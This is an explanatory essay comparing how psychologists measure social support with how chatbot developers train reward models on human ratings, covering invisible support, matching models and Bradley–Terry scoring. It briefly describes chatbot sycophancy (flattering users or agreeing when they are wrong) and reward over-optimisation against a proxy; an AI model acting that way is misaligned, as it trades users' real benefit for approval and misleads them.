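# When the emotional support people rate highest is not the support that helps them

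## Support, ratings and reward models

Social support is the help people get from others when they are in trouble, such as a listening ear, advice, a loan or childcare. Psychologists study it mostly by asking people about the support they received. Many people now also take their troubles to chatbots, and the companies that train chatbots ask people about the replies. Both psychologists and these companies rely heavily on people's opinions of the support, which do not always match what the support did for them.

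*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chatbots from human judgements, gives two possible replies to a user who is panicking the evening before a presentation. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and then rest. Lambert uses the pair only to illustrate style, but suppose the user prefers the warm reply, while the blunt one would have helped more by getting the user to practise three times and feel calmer the next morning. The user's thumbs up for the warm reply would then be sincere, but a poor guide to what the next panicking person needs. The warm reply could easily be the more helpful one, though, since it contains decent advice.

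A rating is the recipient's own evaluation of the support (helpful, pleasant, supportive, a thumbs up), usually given soon afterwards. A benefit is a change in distress, symptoms, coping or progress towards a goal, measured separately from the rating. The same person can report both on the same questionnaire. Kaniasty and van der Meulen (2024), in *Impact of COVID-19 on psychological distress in subsequent stages of the pandemic*, asked Polish adults how effective or useful their family's help had been, which is a rating. They also asked the same people how often they had felt nervous, anxious or on edge in the last thirty days, and repeated this question over a year. Changes in those answers can reveal a benefit.

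People's ratings of support can fail to match its benefits in three ways. First, recipients may not know what helped them. A husband might quietly take over the school run in the week of his wife's exam, for example, and she might never count it as support (psychologists call this invisible support). Second, people may prefer support that helps them less, or even harms them. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is an obvious candidate. Third, people may rate support too early. In *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, a diary study of law students preparing for the bar exam, Shrout, Bolger and colleagues (2009) point out that a warm exchange or a back rub may relax someone at once, while its full benefit appears only after a good night's sleep. Drawbacks can also be delayed, since a sense of owing the other person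 something may take hours or days to build up.

These problems need different fixes. Asking the recipient again a week later may fix a rating that was given too early. It won't fix a blind rating, because the recipient still has nothing to report. When people give higher ratings to support that helps them less, collecting more ratings only produces a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

### Kinds of support

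The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, a guide to how researchers measure the subject, describes a scheme in which trained observers listen to a conversation and count four kinds of supportive behaviour. Emotional support is sympathy and concern, esteem support is positive feedback about the person, informational support is advice, and practical (or "tangible") support is an offer to do something about the problem directly. One friend might tell the panicking presenter that the wait must be awful, another that last month's talk went well, and a third that it is best to open with the main result, while a fourth offers to fix the slides. According to one influential theory, support works best when its kind matches the problem.

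Surveys ask about all of these in two ways. Perceived support is the belief that help would be available if needed, and received support is the particular acts of help that someone actually got. Kaniasty and van der Meulen illustrate perceived support with agreement that one can easily find someone to talk to about one's troubles, and received support with a question about how often somebody gave, loaned or offered money. Perceived support is an expectation about the future and received support is closer to a count, so neither is a rating in the sense above.

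Perceived and received support overlap only partly. *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers* pooled ten studies with 2,142 participants and found a correlation (r) of 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of r gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about 18%. People who believe they could get help tend to have received more of it, but many people have one without the other.

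Part of the explanation is that perceived support depends heavily on the particular relationship, so someone who comforts one roommate may do little for another. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* cites a meta-analysis of how supportive people judge others to be, covering groups as different as marines, college roommates and medical residents. The particular pairing of judge and provider accounted for 62% of the variation in these judgements, the judge's general tendency to see others as supportive for 27%, and agreement that some providers are more supportive than others for 7%.

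### Why received support looks weak

The largest summary of this research is *Social support and psychological adjustment* (2024), which combined 60 meta-analyses covering more than 2,700 studies and 2.1 million participants. Support correlated with psychological adjustment at r = 0.24 (95% CI 0.22 to 0.26), a dependable but modest association that accounts for about 6% of the variation in adjustment. Correlations in the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.07 to 0.41, and the six that controlled for other relevant influences averaged 0.17. Perceived support correlated more strongly with adjustment than received support did.

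*Association between Social Support and Depressive Symptoms in Informal Caregivers* (Gutiérrez-Sánchez, Orgeta and colleagues, 2023), a narrower meta-analysis, gives an idea of how big that difference can be. It pooled 93 studies of unpaid carers of ill or elderly adults. More perceived support went with fewer depressive symptoms (a correlation of −0.35 across 78 studies), and so did more received support, but more weakly (−0.14 across 12 studies). Squared, these correlations correspond to roughly 12% and 2% of the variation in symptoms. The second figure rests on only 12 studies, but Wethington and Kessler (1986), in *Perceived Support, Received Support, and Adjustment to Stressful Life Events*, found the same ordering in a large American survey. They also found signs that received support works partly through perceived support, because being helped makes people more confident that they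 will be helped again. If that is right, comparing the two correlations understates how much received support helps.

Acts of support may do more than these findings suggest, because people in worse trouble receive more help. Suppose ten people have a distress score of 3 out of 10 and another ten have a score of 8. Friends help only the second group, and their help lowers each person's distress by one point. A survey taken afterwards would find an average distress of 7 among the people who received help and 3 among those who did not. Help would be associated with more distress in the data, even though it lowered the distress of everyone who received it.

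In *Spousal Support for Patients With Rheumatoid Arthritis*, when patients' morning pain increased, they later reported more solicitous support from their spouses, meaning attentive care in response to the pain (b = 0.13, p = 0.004). The spouses also reported giving more of it. Esteem support did not increase.

The Polish data also fit the pattern, but they favour ratings in one respect, because the ratings carried information that the amount of help did not. Kaniasty and van der Meulen surveyed 1,245 adults three times between July 2021 and August 2022. In every survey, people who had received more help were more distressed, even after adjustment for pandemic stressors and other life events. People who rated the help they got as better were less distressed, though someone who is feeling all right may also judge their family's efforts more kindly. Higher ratings in the first survey predicted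 lower distress in the second, but ratings in the second did not reliably predict distress in the third.

People in trouble tend to receive more help, but that probably doesn't explain everything. Diary studies by Bolger, Shrout and others found that people under acute stress felt worse the day after they reported emotional support from their partner, even after accounting for how they felt on the day of the support. Shrout and colleagues describe simulations that tested two explanations in which support does no harm. The first was that distress simply brought in support, but the statistical model did not mistake this for harm from support. The second, more serious possibility was that an outside event, such as a bad day, raised both distress and support. The researchers judged this implausible given how large the observed effects were.

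Maisel and Gable (2009), in *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, ran a more direct check using two weeks of diaries from 67 couples and found that one day's mood did not predict whether people told their partner about a problem the next day. This weakens the reverse explanation over days, but it is little evidence about months of illness or unemployment, where most survey correlations come from. The gap between perceived and received support is therefore partly due to who gets help, but it is hard to tell from surveys how much. Studies that follow the same people closely, or that assign support at random, can measure this much better.

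### How a reward model is built

Developers who want a chatbot to reply well to the panicking presenter need a measure of reply quality, and the standard one is human preference. They usually train the chatbot on these preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In Lambert's account, developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

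The middle step starts with a message and two replies, A and B. A person picks the better one, and the developers gather many thousands of such choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small layer on top that converts the model's internal representation of the finished reply into a single number, the score r. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public set of human comparisons, describes reward models of this type that start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The scores are arbitrary at first, and training adjusts them until the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

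The Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose the warm reply. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 would give 88. Training widens the difference slightly if the next person chooses the warm reply, and narrows it by almost three times as much if they choose the blunt one, because the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.27. Over many comparisons, the difference settles at the value that best fits people's choices.

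The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to both changes no prediction and the scale has no natural zero. A high score therefore means that people would tend to pick this reply over the alternatives. It doesn't show whether any of the replies helped anyone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes reward models in general as proxies fitted to comparisons, which should not be treated as absolute measures. The score reflects whatever the people comparing replies responded to, which in the presenter's case might be sound advice or tone.

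Developers can use thumbs in much the same way, by training a model to predict the probability that a user will give a single reply a thumbs up. The person who presses the thumb is usually the person who wanted help, whereas a paid annotator comparing two replies is reading about a stranger's problem. By the definition above, the thumb is therefore a rating, and the annotator's choice is only a guess at one.

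The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N replies to the same message and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are normally distributed and N = 16, the chosen reply scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the score and the benefit to the person are jointly normal with correlation ρ, this selection raises the expected benefit by about 1.8 × ρ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 yields a worthwhile gain of about half a standard deviation. If the correlation is zero, there is no gain, however large N is. At −0.3, selection lowers the expected benefit by about half a standard deviation, even though the scores rise as much as before.

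Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, changes the chatbot itself so that it normally writes high-scoring replies. Lambert warns that this process is prone to over-optimisation because the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want.

Training signals now come from experts, other AI models and automatic checks as well as from human preferences. In constitutional AI, a model judges replies against written principles, and developers train on those judgements. Rubrics are more specific, with criteria for the particular message. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes newer reward models that write a short critique of a reply before they score it. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without opinions because software can check whether an answer is right. But no software can determine from the text of a reply whether the person who panicked in the evening was calmer by morning.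 Unless somebody asks that person the next day, the signal is still a judgement of the reply by the user, a paid stranger or another model.

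## Help that the recipient does not notice

*Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review of this research, counts support as invisible when the helper acts so indirectly that the recipient does not interpret it as help. For example, a husband might take over the school run during his wife's exam week, but he gets no credit if she attributes her free mornings to luck. She might never find out who drove the children, or she might know and think of it as an ordinary chore.

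In diary studies, low moods followed support that people reported receiving but did not seem to follow support they had not noticed, which led psychologists to take an interest in unnoticed help. If that is right, ratings miss some of the best support. The evidence is mixed, though, and the strongest result is about progress towards personal goals rather than relief from distress.

### The bar exam diaries

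Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. In daily diaries, the examinees recorded their mood and whether their partner had supported them, and the partners recorded whether they had given any support. Examinees cannot report help that they did not notice, so the researchers counted a day as one of invisible support if the partner reported giving support and the examinee reported receiving none.

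Maisel and Gable later sorted days in the same way in their diary study of couples, who were living together but not preparing for an exam. Their counts, which treat each partner in turn as the possible recipient, give an idea of how common each combination is:

| | Recipient reports support | Recipient reports no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner reports giving support** | Visible support, both agree (683 days) | Invisible support, by inference (318 days) |
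| **Partner reports giving none** | Visible support, only the recipient reports it (337 days) | No support (538 days) |

The two partners disagreed on 655 of the 1,876 days, or about 35%.

The bar examinees' distress rose least on days of invisible support, when the partner reported helping and the examinee reported no help. Support that the examinee did report was associated with more anxiety and depressed mood. Maisel and Gable found a similar pattern. Compared with days when neither partner reported support, anxiety was 0.45 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale when both reported it. On invisible-support days it was only 0.07 points higher, an increase small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

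Bad days particularly complicate this comparison because Maisel and Gable's participants could report support only if they had told their partner about something bad that happened that day. A day of visible support was therefore almost by definition a bad day, while on many days of invisible support the supposed recipient may have had little to complain about. Bar examinees' days are more alike because they all face the same exam, but they still have good and bad days.

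### Advice addressed to somebody else

Bolger and Amarel (2007) avoided this problem in three experiments by randomly assigning the kind of help each participant received. They led women students to expect to give a speech, which put them in much the same position as the panicking presenter. Another person in the room was secretly working with the researchers. In the visible condition, this person told the participant that a good talk should begin with a summary and finish with a strong conclusion. In the invisible condition, the participant overheard this person ask the experimenter whether that was the best way to structure a talk.

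Women who overheard the advice reported the least distress, while direct advice either had no effect or made distress worse. Those who received indirect advice were also more confident that other people saw them as capable, which partly explained their better mood.

Random assignment rules out the bad-day explanation, but the two versions differed in more than visibility. The person giving direct advice sounds like an expert, whereas the person asking the experimenter sounds unsure, and just hearing that somebody else is unsure too may be calming. The helper was also a stranger, and unrequested advice from a stranger may hurt when the same words from a husband or wife would not.

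### Filmed conversations

In 2010, psychologists at the University of Minnesota published a study of invisible support in real conversations. They filmed 85 couples for seven minutes while one partner, picked at random, talked about something they wanted to change about themselves, such as their time management or how little they exercised. Eight observers then scored how much visible and invisible support the other partner gave. Helpers scored high on invisible support if they made a point through a story about a third person, or if they kept the conversation equal and drew attention away from the recipient's difficulties.

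Subtle support seemed to help most when recipients did not notice it. Invisible support did not generally predict changes in mood on its own. It was associated with declines in anger and anxiety mainly when recipients also reported receiving little support. For practical support, this combination was also associated with recipients' growing confidence in their abilities. For emotional support, the result for anxiety held only for men.

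Recipients often noticed the emotional support that observers scored as invisible. Their reports of how much emotional support they had received correlated at 0.41 with the observers' scores for invisible support, but only 0.21 with the scores for visible support. A story about a friend's similar trouble may seem subtle to an observer and still feel like support to the person hearing it. The observers' scores therefore describe a style of helping, not whether the recipient noticed the help.

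The study's lead researcher later ran an experiment to test cause and effect. In *Attention and support visibility in the receipt of social support*, Rutherford (2013) gave 114 people a mildly stressful task and a note they believed came from their partner. The note contained visible support, invisible support or no support, and some participants had to read it while distracted by a second task. Rutherford expected distracted readers of the note with invisible support to notice the least support and benefit the most. Some results leaned towards the theory, but she found little evidence for her main predictions. A written note is a clumsy way to deliver subtle support, so the results don't count heavily against the theory. Still, her experiment combined real couples with random assignment, which neither the diary studies nor the speech experiments did.

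### Progress that the ratings missed

Girme et al. (2013), in *When Visibility Matters*, filmed 61 couples at a New Zealand university and followed them for a year. The partners were 23 years old on average and had been together for almost three years. Each chose what they most wanted to improve about themselves, and the couple discussed it for five minutes. Three trained observers scored the emotional support in each conversation from 1 to 7. Visible support included open affection and direct reassurance about the problem, while invisible support included fixing the other person's hair, joking about something unrelated, or describing how someone else had coped with a similar difficulty.

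Right after each conversation, recipients rated how supported and helped they felt and how much they valued and appreciated their partner's input. The paper calls the average of these answers "perceived support", but it is a rating of the support. Recipients also rated how successful the discussion had been in bringing about change. Interviewers then telephoned every three months to ask how much the recipient had changed and how successful their efforts had been.

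Upset recipients gave higher ratings when their partner gave more visible support. Among highly distressed recipients, defined as one standard deviation above the average, each extra point of visible support went with 0.45 points more rated support and 0.32 points more discussion success. Calmer recipients, one standard deviation below the average, felt about equally supported whatever their partner did, but they rated the discussion 0.28 points less successful for each extra point of visible support. The average distress score was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the "highly distressed" group was at about 3.8, close to the middle of the scale.

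Invisible support was not reliably related to either rating, whether the recipient was upset or calm. But over the following year, each extra point of invisible support was associated with 0.36 points more goal achievement on a seven-point scale (standard error 0.13). The figure for visible support was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

This is the clearest case in the literature on invisible support of a rating not matching the benefit. In the diary studies, recipients did not rate help they hadn't noticed, so there was no rating to compare with their mood. Here, recipients rated a conversation that contained the invisible support, outsiders measured that support, and recipients reported the benefit months later in answer to a separate question. If two people both rate their conversation at 5.5, but one person's partner scored 1 for invisible support and the other's scored 4, the statistical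 model predicts that the second person will report about one point more goal achievement over the year.

The partners who gave the help were aware of it. Those whom the observers scored higher for invisible support also said that they had been more supportive. Researchers usually ask the recipient, who did not notice the help.

Recipients' ratings of their partner's support still predicted progress better than chance. Recipients who rated that support one point higher later reported 0.19 points more goal achievement, even after adjustment for invisible support. A typical difference between recipients (one standard deviation) in rated support corresponded to about 0.23 points of achievement, compared with 0.32 for invisible support. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would have missed this somewhat larger contribution.

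The evidence is thin for such a striking result. Only 55 couples took part in any follow-up, and 14 of the original 61 separated during the year. The recipients judged their own progress, with no outside record to check it against. Nobody assigned the partners to be subtle, so those who were may have differed in other ways, although the result held after adjustment for relationship quality. The apparent lack of a link between invisible support and ratings is also less certain than it sounds. Each additional point of invisible support was associated with 0.17 more points of rated support, with a standard error of 0.13, compared with an average of 0.22 for visible support. The estimate for invisible support is compatible with no relationship, but also with one as strong as the average for visible support.

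### Why noticing help might hurt

The explanation researchers have tested most is that visible help threatens the recipient's sense of competence, because an offer of help can imply that they could not manage alone. The speech experiments support this fairly directly, and Girme et al. use it to explain why calm recipients thought less of discussions in which their partner reassured them a lot. People with low self-esteem also tend to be more defensive when they receive visible help.

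*Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* used three weeks of diaries from couples to test which people feel worse after a partner's emotional support. It found this effect in people with dependent attitudes, whose sense of worth rests on other people's approval, but not in perfectionists, whose sense of worth rests on performance. This result is harder to explain if visible support hurts only by casting doubt on competence, because perfectionists should then suffer at least as much.

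Another possible explanation is that visible support makes people feel indebted. In a diary study by Gleason and colleagues (2008), described by Girme et al., people felt closer to their partner on days when they received visible support, but they were also in a worse mood if they had not given any support in return. Indebtedness would explain this, since returning the favour would settle the debt. It is less clear that anyone feels indebted to a chatbot, which people regard as unable to care about them (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026).

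Support can also draw attention to the problem. Asking someone how they feel about tomorrow's exam reminds them of it. This would explain why timing matters so much. Visible emotional support seemed to do harm in the week before the bar exam, and visible support did not help women who were about to speak and probably most needed to concentrate. The upset recipients in New Zealand had sat down to talk about their goal, so a partner's reassurance did not interrupt anything.

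The benefits of invisible support might be larger outside the Western samples that supply most of the evidence. Girme et al. cite research in which people of Asian descent benefited more from support that did not mention their personal troubles. In one experiment, Asian participants had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they wrote a letter about a group close to them than when they wrote one asking for help.

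None of this fully explains why invisible support would still matter a year later. Girme et al. suggest that people who do not notice the help credit themselves with their progress and so keep working, whereas people who know that someone is there to help may try less hard. A story about how a friend coped could also teach the recipient a way of seeing the problem that they later adopt as their own. The researchers did not measure either process. They did check whether supportive partners simply kept the couple talking about the goal, but neither kind of support predicted how often couples discussed it afterwards.

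### Responsive help

Maisel and Gable thought the focus on visibility missed the more basic question of whether the help was any good. They measured how responsive the support was by asking recipients who had told their partner about a problem to rate how far the partner understood them, valued their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. Partners rated their own efforts in the same terms. The researchers then split the days into high and low at the average, about 4 out of 5, so support on a "low" day was often middling rather than terrible.

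The table gives the difference from a day on which neither partner reported support, in points on a five-point scale. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| | Only recipient reports support, low responsiveness | Only recipient reports support, high responsiveness | Only partner reports support, low responsiveness | Only partner reports support, high responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
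| Sadness | +0.28* | +0.02 | +0.14* | −0.01 |
| Anxiety | +0.32* | +0.15* | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| Connectedness | −0.48* | +0.17* | −0.23* | +0.06 |
| Security in the relationship | −0.21* | +0.09* | −0.14 | 0.00 |

When recipients noticed responsive support, they were no sadder than on days without support and felt closer to their partner, although they were still somewhat more anxious. Unresponsive support went with more sadness even when the recipient had not noticed it. Maisel and Gable call responsive support beneficial, and the noticed kind was beneficial for the relationship. But neither kind of responsive support went with less sadness or anxiety than a day without support, so for mood, "beneficial" means at most that people did not feel worse. That may be good enough if something had gone wrong that day.

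These results are fairly favorable to ratings as a measure of whether support helps. When recipients noticed support, they rated its responsiveness themselves, and higher ratings went with better moods and closer relationships. Part of this link could come from mood affecting the ratings, since a person who is miserable at bedtime may judge their partner more harshly. The previous day's mood did not predict how responsive people found their partner, but mood could still have affected ratings made the same evening. The results for invisible support partly avoid this problem because the partner rated the responsiveness and the recipient reported the mood.

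Responsiveness is also a broad idea, and later work on the regulatory effectiveness of support tries to specify which of the recipient's needs the help must meet.

*Does support need to be seen?* (2018) combined three diary studies with 322 married couples in total. It again found that people were more satisfied with the relationship on days when they noticed support, though they were also more anxious. Invisible support had no detectable effect on the same day, but recipients were more satisfied with the relationship the next day. The third study suggested that this was because, after a day of invisible support, people were happier with things like their partner's help around the house and the time they spent together.

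A delayed question can therefore pick up some of the value of help that the recipient did not notice, as long as it asks about the relationship in general. The wife might say on Friday that her marriage is going well without connecting this with Thursday's school run. A researcher could learn from her answer that something had gone right, but not what her husband should do again. The gain was in relationship satisfaction, so it does not show that she felt less anxious about her exam.

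### What two diaries can establish

Most studies of invisible support rely on comparing two people's memories. When a partner reports helping and the recipient reports nothing, the help may have been subtle, but the partner may also have exaggerated, the recipient may have forgotten, or the two may disagree about what counts as support. Subtle help cannot explain days when only the recipient reported support, yet Maisel and Gable counted slightly more of these (337) than days when only the partner reported it (318), which suggests that ordinary disagreement is common.

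Random mistakes would mostly blur the differences between kinds of day. A more serious worry is that mood affects what people notice. Suppose a husband cooks the same dinner on ten evenings, and it has no effect on his wife's anxiety. On four bad days, when her anxiety is 3 out of 5, she is grateful and records it as support. On six calm days, when her anxiety is 1, she doesn't think to mention it. The diaries would show six days of invisible support with low anxiety and four days of visible support with high anxiety, even though the dinners made no difference. Adjusting for the previous day's mood, as these studies do, would not remove this bias if her mood changes from one day to the next.

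Reports of support seem to depend a good deal on who is reporting. In *Daily Sleep Quality and Support in Romantic Relationships*, a preregistered diary study, people's reports of the support they received on a given day correlated at 0.60 with their own reports of the support they gave, but at only 0.38 with their partner's reports of giving that support. Couples may really exchange favours on the same days, which would explain part of the first correlation. Even so, the difference between partners' accounts will reflect a lot besides unnoticed help.

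In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, Kroemeke and Kubicka (2018) gave questionnaires to 31 married couples in Poland. They computed invisible support as the amount one spouse reported giving minus the amount the other reported receiving. Across women and men together, it had no reliable relationship with depressive symptoms or sense of purpose. Among women, however, more invisible support from a husband was associated with more depressive symptoms (b = 0.62, p = 0.002). They suggest that the women expected support they could see.

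That could be right, since a woman going through a long and painful treatment may well need to know that her husband is supporting her. But the subtraction can produce this result without any hidden help. Women who reported receiving more support were less depressed (b = −0.67), while the amount of support husbands reported giving had no clear relationship with their wives' symptoms (b = 0.15, p = 0.32). If two husbands report giving 3.5 on the four-point scale, and one wife reports receiving 3.5 and the other 2.5, the second husband gets a score of 1 for invisible support. His wife may simply have received less than he thinks, or her depression may have affected her answer. The couples also answered only once, and two-thirds of those who agreed to take part never returned the questionnaires.

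The New Zealand study used trained observers and so avoided the subtraction, which is a good reason to give it more weight than the diaries. But as the Minnesota correlations showed, behaviour that looks subtle to observers may be obvious to the recipient.

The most direct challenge to the original finding came from some of the same researchers. Shrout and colleagues again studied people taking the bar exam, this time having 312 law graduates and their partners keep diaries for five weeks, and failed to replicate the advantage of invisible support. When partners reported giving emotional support, the examinees' moods were worse that evening, the next morning and the next evening. Examinees felt more vigorous that evening and the next when they themselves reported receiving emotional support. These results are nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts, although partners may have offered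 more comfort when they could see that a difficult period was coming.

Other diary data also count against the idea that noticing help generally makes people feel worse. In the sleep study, people reported slightly less negative emotion on days when they reported more support from their partner (a correlation of −0.15). *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* found that adults reported less negative emotion in daily life when they had recently received practical help. Its proposed explanation is that help benefits people when they need it, particularly if it comes from someone close to them, but getting a lot of help over a long period may leave them feeling inadequate or angry.

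## Matching the kind of support to the problem

If help benefits people mainly when they need it, a helper has to know what kind they need. In 1990 the psychologists Cutrona and Russell proposed the optimal matching model, which predicts the most useful kind of support mainly from whether the person can control the event that upset them. According to the model, information and practical help are most useful for controllable events, and emotional support is most useful for uncontrollable ones.

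*Communicating Social Support in Computer-mediated Contexts* (Rains, Peterson and Wright, 2015) explains the reasoning. The model adds network support to the four kinds described earlier, which means connecting someone with other people or strengthening their existing ties. Information and practical help count as "action-facilitating" because they help a person do something about the problem. Emotional, esteem and network support count as "nurturant" because they help with the feelings the problem causes.

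The panicking presenter has a controllable problem, since tomorrow's talk depends partly on what they do tonight. A friend who suggests opening with the main result, or fixes a confusing chart, improves the talk and so gives the presenter less to panic about. Sympathy would be kind, but it wouldn't improve the slides.

Suppose a woman's father has died. She can do nothing about the death, so advice can achieve little, and a friend who offers it may seem to imply that she is grieving the wrong way. A friend who sits with her and lets her talk may still ease her grief.

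Many events don't fit into one category. A law graduate has some control over the bar exam until it ends, and then none during the weeks of waiting for the result. According to the model, the same partner should help with the revision timetable beforehand and offer comfort afterwards. The bereaved woman also has a funeral to arrange, and may be glad of a recommendation for an undertaker. The model predicts which kinds of support will help more, but Rains and colleagues stress that it does not make the other kinds useless.

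In the model, the most useful kind of support also depends on whether the event involves a gain or a loss, which part of life it affects, and how long its consequences last. For example, someone whose illness is driving friends away should benefit particularly from nurturant support, because it restores a sense of connection. Cutrona and Russell developed these parts of the theory less fully than the part about control.

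Cutrona defined the most beneficial support as the kind that best prevents harm to physical or mental health. The model is therefore about benefit, but many researchers who tested it measured how people rated the support. They also used "matching" to mean a fit with the event, with what the person wants, or with what the person needs. These can differ. For example, a student who has not revised for next week's exam has a controllable problem, may want sympathy, and may need someone to explain the second half of the course.

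### Fit with the event

In 1992 Cutrona and Suhr had 60 married people tell their spouse about something stressful in their lives. Observers judged how controllable each event was and counted how often the spouse gave each of the five kinds of support. The outcome was the stressed person's rating of the support.

The spouses behaved much as the model recommends, giving the most information when their partner had a lot of control over the event. The ratings fitted the model less well, because controllability affected how people rated information but not how they rated the other four kinds of support. The model predicts that people will particularly value emotional support when nothing can be done about the event, but the ratings did not show this. Cutrona and Suhr called their results "limited support" for the model.

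Even the result for information is a little uncertain, because it was one of five comparisons. If controllability made no difference to any of them, and each independently had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). But the model did predict a difference for information, so this result is more credible than an unpredicted one would be.

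Evaluations also depended on whether the spouse could control the event, a factor the simple version of the model leaves out. If a woman is stressed because her husband keeps working late, she may not welcome his tips on how to manage the evenings alone.

Rains and colleagues looked for matching on a larger scale by combining 41 analyses of support messages that people with illnesses exchanged online. Nurturant messages were more common for illnesses that were more likely to damage relationships or cause death. Information and practical help were more common for chronic illnesses. The researchers had also predicted more information and practical help for controllable illnesses, but their list of main findings does not include this pattern, even though control is central to the model. They counted messages and did not measure how people rated the support or whether it helped them, so a kind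 of support may have been common because it works or because it is easy to type.

Control may be the wrong feature to look at. In *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021) distinguish help that changes the situation from help that changes how the person sees it or responds to it, and argue that the better choice depends on the person's emotion. The presenter is anxious and the bereaved woman is sad, so they fall into different groups whether people are sorted by emotion or by control. But a patient waiting for a biopsy result is anxious and has no control. This patient belongs with the bereaved woman under the optimal matching model, but with the presenter when people are sorted by emotion.

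### Fit with what the person wants

In a later test with 59 married couples, researchers judged whether support matched by what the stressed partner said rather than by the event. Emotional support counted as a match if that person expressed feelings, and information counted if they asked for it. The outcomes were again judgements of how sensitive the other partner seemed and how satisfied people were with their marriage.

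People who expressed feelings and got emotional support saw their partner as more sensitive. Those who got something else tended to see their partner as less sensitive, which was associated with lower marital satisfaction. People who asked for information and got it did not see their partner as more sensitive, although criticism or sarcasm made the partner seem less sensitive. Perhaps people simply expect questions to be answered. Anyone who judged support by how sensitive it seemed would then undervalue good answers.

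Some preferences depend more on the person than on the conversation. Denise Marigold, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, and her colleagues compared two responses to bad news. Positive reframing offers optimism and encouragement, while negative validation tells the person that their reaction is normal and reasonable. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* gives "at least you learned something" as an example of reframing and "that really sucks" as an example of validation. According to Truthdig's *Don't Try to Cheer Me Up, Man*, the research covered about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and six scenarios.

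People with low self-esteem tended to resist reframing and usually preferred validation. In Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up* (2014), Marigold explains that such people want their loved ones to see them as they see themselves. Encouragement can therefore make them feel misunderstood.

This preference is a rating, so it doesn't show that validation leaves people with low self-esteem better off. Reframing might help them even while it annoys them, or it might fail because they reject it. The finding does show that averaging everyone's ratings of "at least you learned something" would hide a disagreement between people with high and low self-esteem.

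The most detailed evidence on wanted support comes from diaries. In *Disappointment's sting is greater than help's balm* (2013), Bar-Kalifa and Rafaeli had two groups of couples (44 and 38) record for 21 days how much emotional and practical support they wanted, how much they received, their mood, and how they felt about the relationship. Mood is a benefit in the sense used here. Feelings about the relationship are closer to a rating, though they concern the partner more than any particular act of support. The researchers borrowed a scheme from signal detection, the study of how well people pick out a signal from noise, which distinguishes hits, misses and false alarms:

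| | Person receives support | Person receives none |
|---|---|---|
| **Person wants support** | Match (hit): better relationship if the support was emotional, no clear link with mood | Too little (miss): worse mood and worse relationship |
| **Person wants none** | Too much (false alarm): little difference | Nothing wanted and nothing given |

Getting too little of either emotional or practical support was linked to worse mood and a worse relationship. Getting the right amount of practical support had no clear link with either outcome, while getting the right amount of emotional support was clearly linked only to relationship quality.

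This may understate the benefit of matching, because people mostly want support when something has gone wrong. Suppose a man's mood is 4 out of 5 on a quiet day, and an argument at work lowers it to 3. If his wife's support brings it back to 4, the day looks no better than a quiet one, even though she raised his mood by a point. If she doesn't notice, his mood stays at 3 and the day looks a point worse. Compared with a quiet day, matched support would appear useless and missing support harmful, though both results reflect the same one-point effect of her support.

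Bar-Kalifa and Rafaeli partly dealt with this problem in their second group, where they found that stress alone did not account for the harm of too little support. On days when people got too little support, they also saw their partner as less responsive, which helped to explain why they felt worse. This finding rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it does not show how much the matched support helped.

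Too much support looks worse over a longer period. *Too much of a good thing* (2009) followed 103 newlywed couples through their first five years of marriage and asked them five times about support and marital satisfaction. Satisfaction tended to decline as spouses increasingly received either too little or too much support, but too much was the greater risk. It was at least as damaging as too little for information, emotional support, esteem support and practical help.

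The two results could both be right. One evening of unwanted advice is easy to ignore, but after five years of it a person may conclude that their spouse thinks they are incompetent. The newlywed study also measured satisfaction with the marriage, not distress. And dissatisfaction could cause the mismatch in support. If a wife wants four hours of help a week and gets four, the support matches what she wants. If she later falls out of love and wants only two, the same four hours become too much.

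Experiments can better separate these explanations. In a doctoral thesis on support in sport, Fu (2019) ran two experiments comparing getting the support one wanted with getting too little or too much. People generally had better psychological outcomes when they got the support they wanted. Their performance, a clearer benefit, depended on this match in only one of the two experiments.

Stress hormones are another measure that does not depend on people's opinions. The National Communication Association's *Providing Emotional Support That Facilitates Stress Recovery* (2015) describes a study in which 103 dating couples came to a laboratory. One partner in each couple did a series of stressful tasks and then received invented negative feedback, and the couple talked about the experience for eight minutes. Researchers used saliva samples from before and after the conversation to measure how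 quickly the stressed partner's cortisol fell, since a faster fall indicates better recovery from stress.

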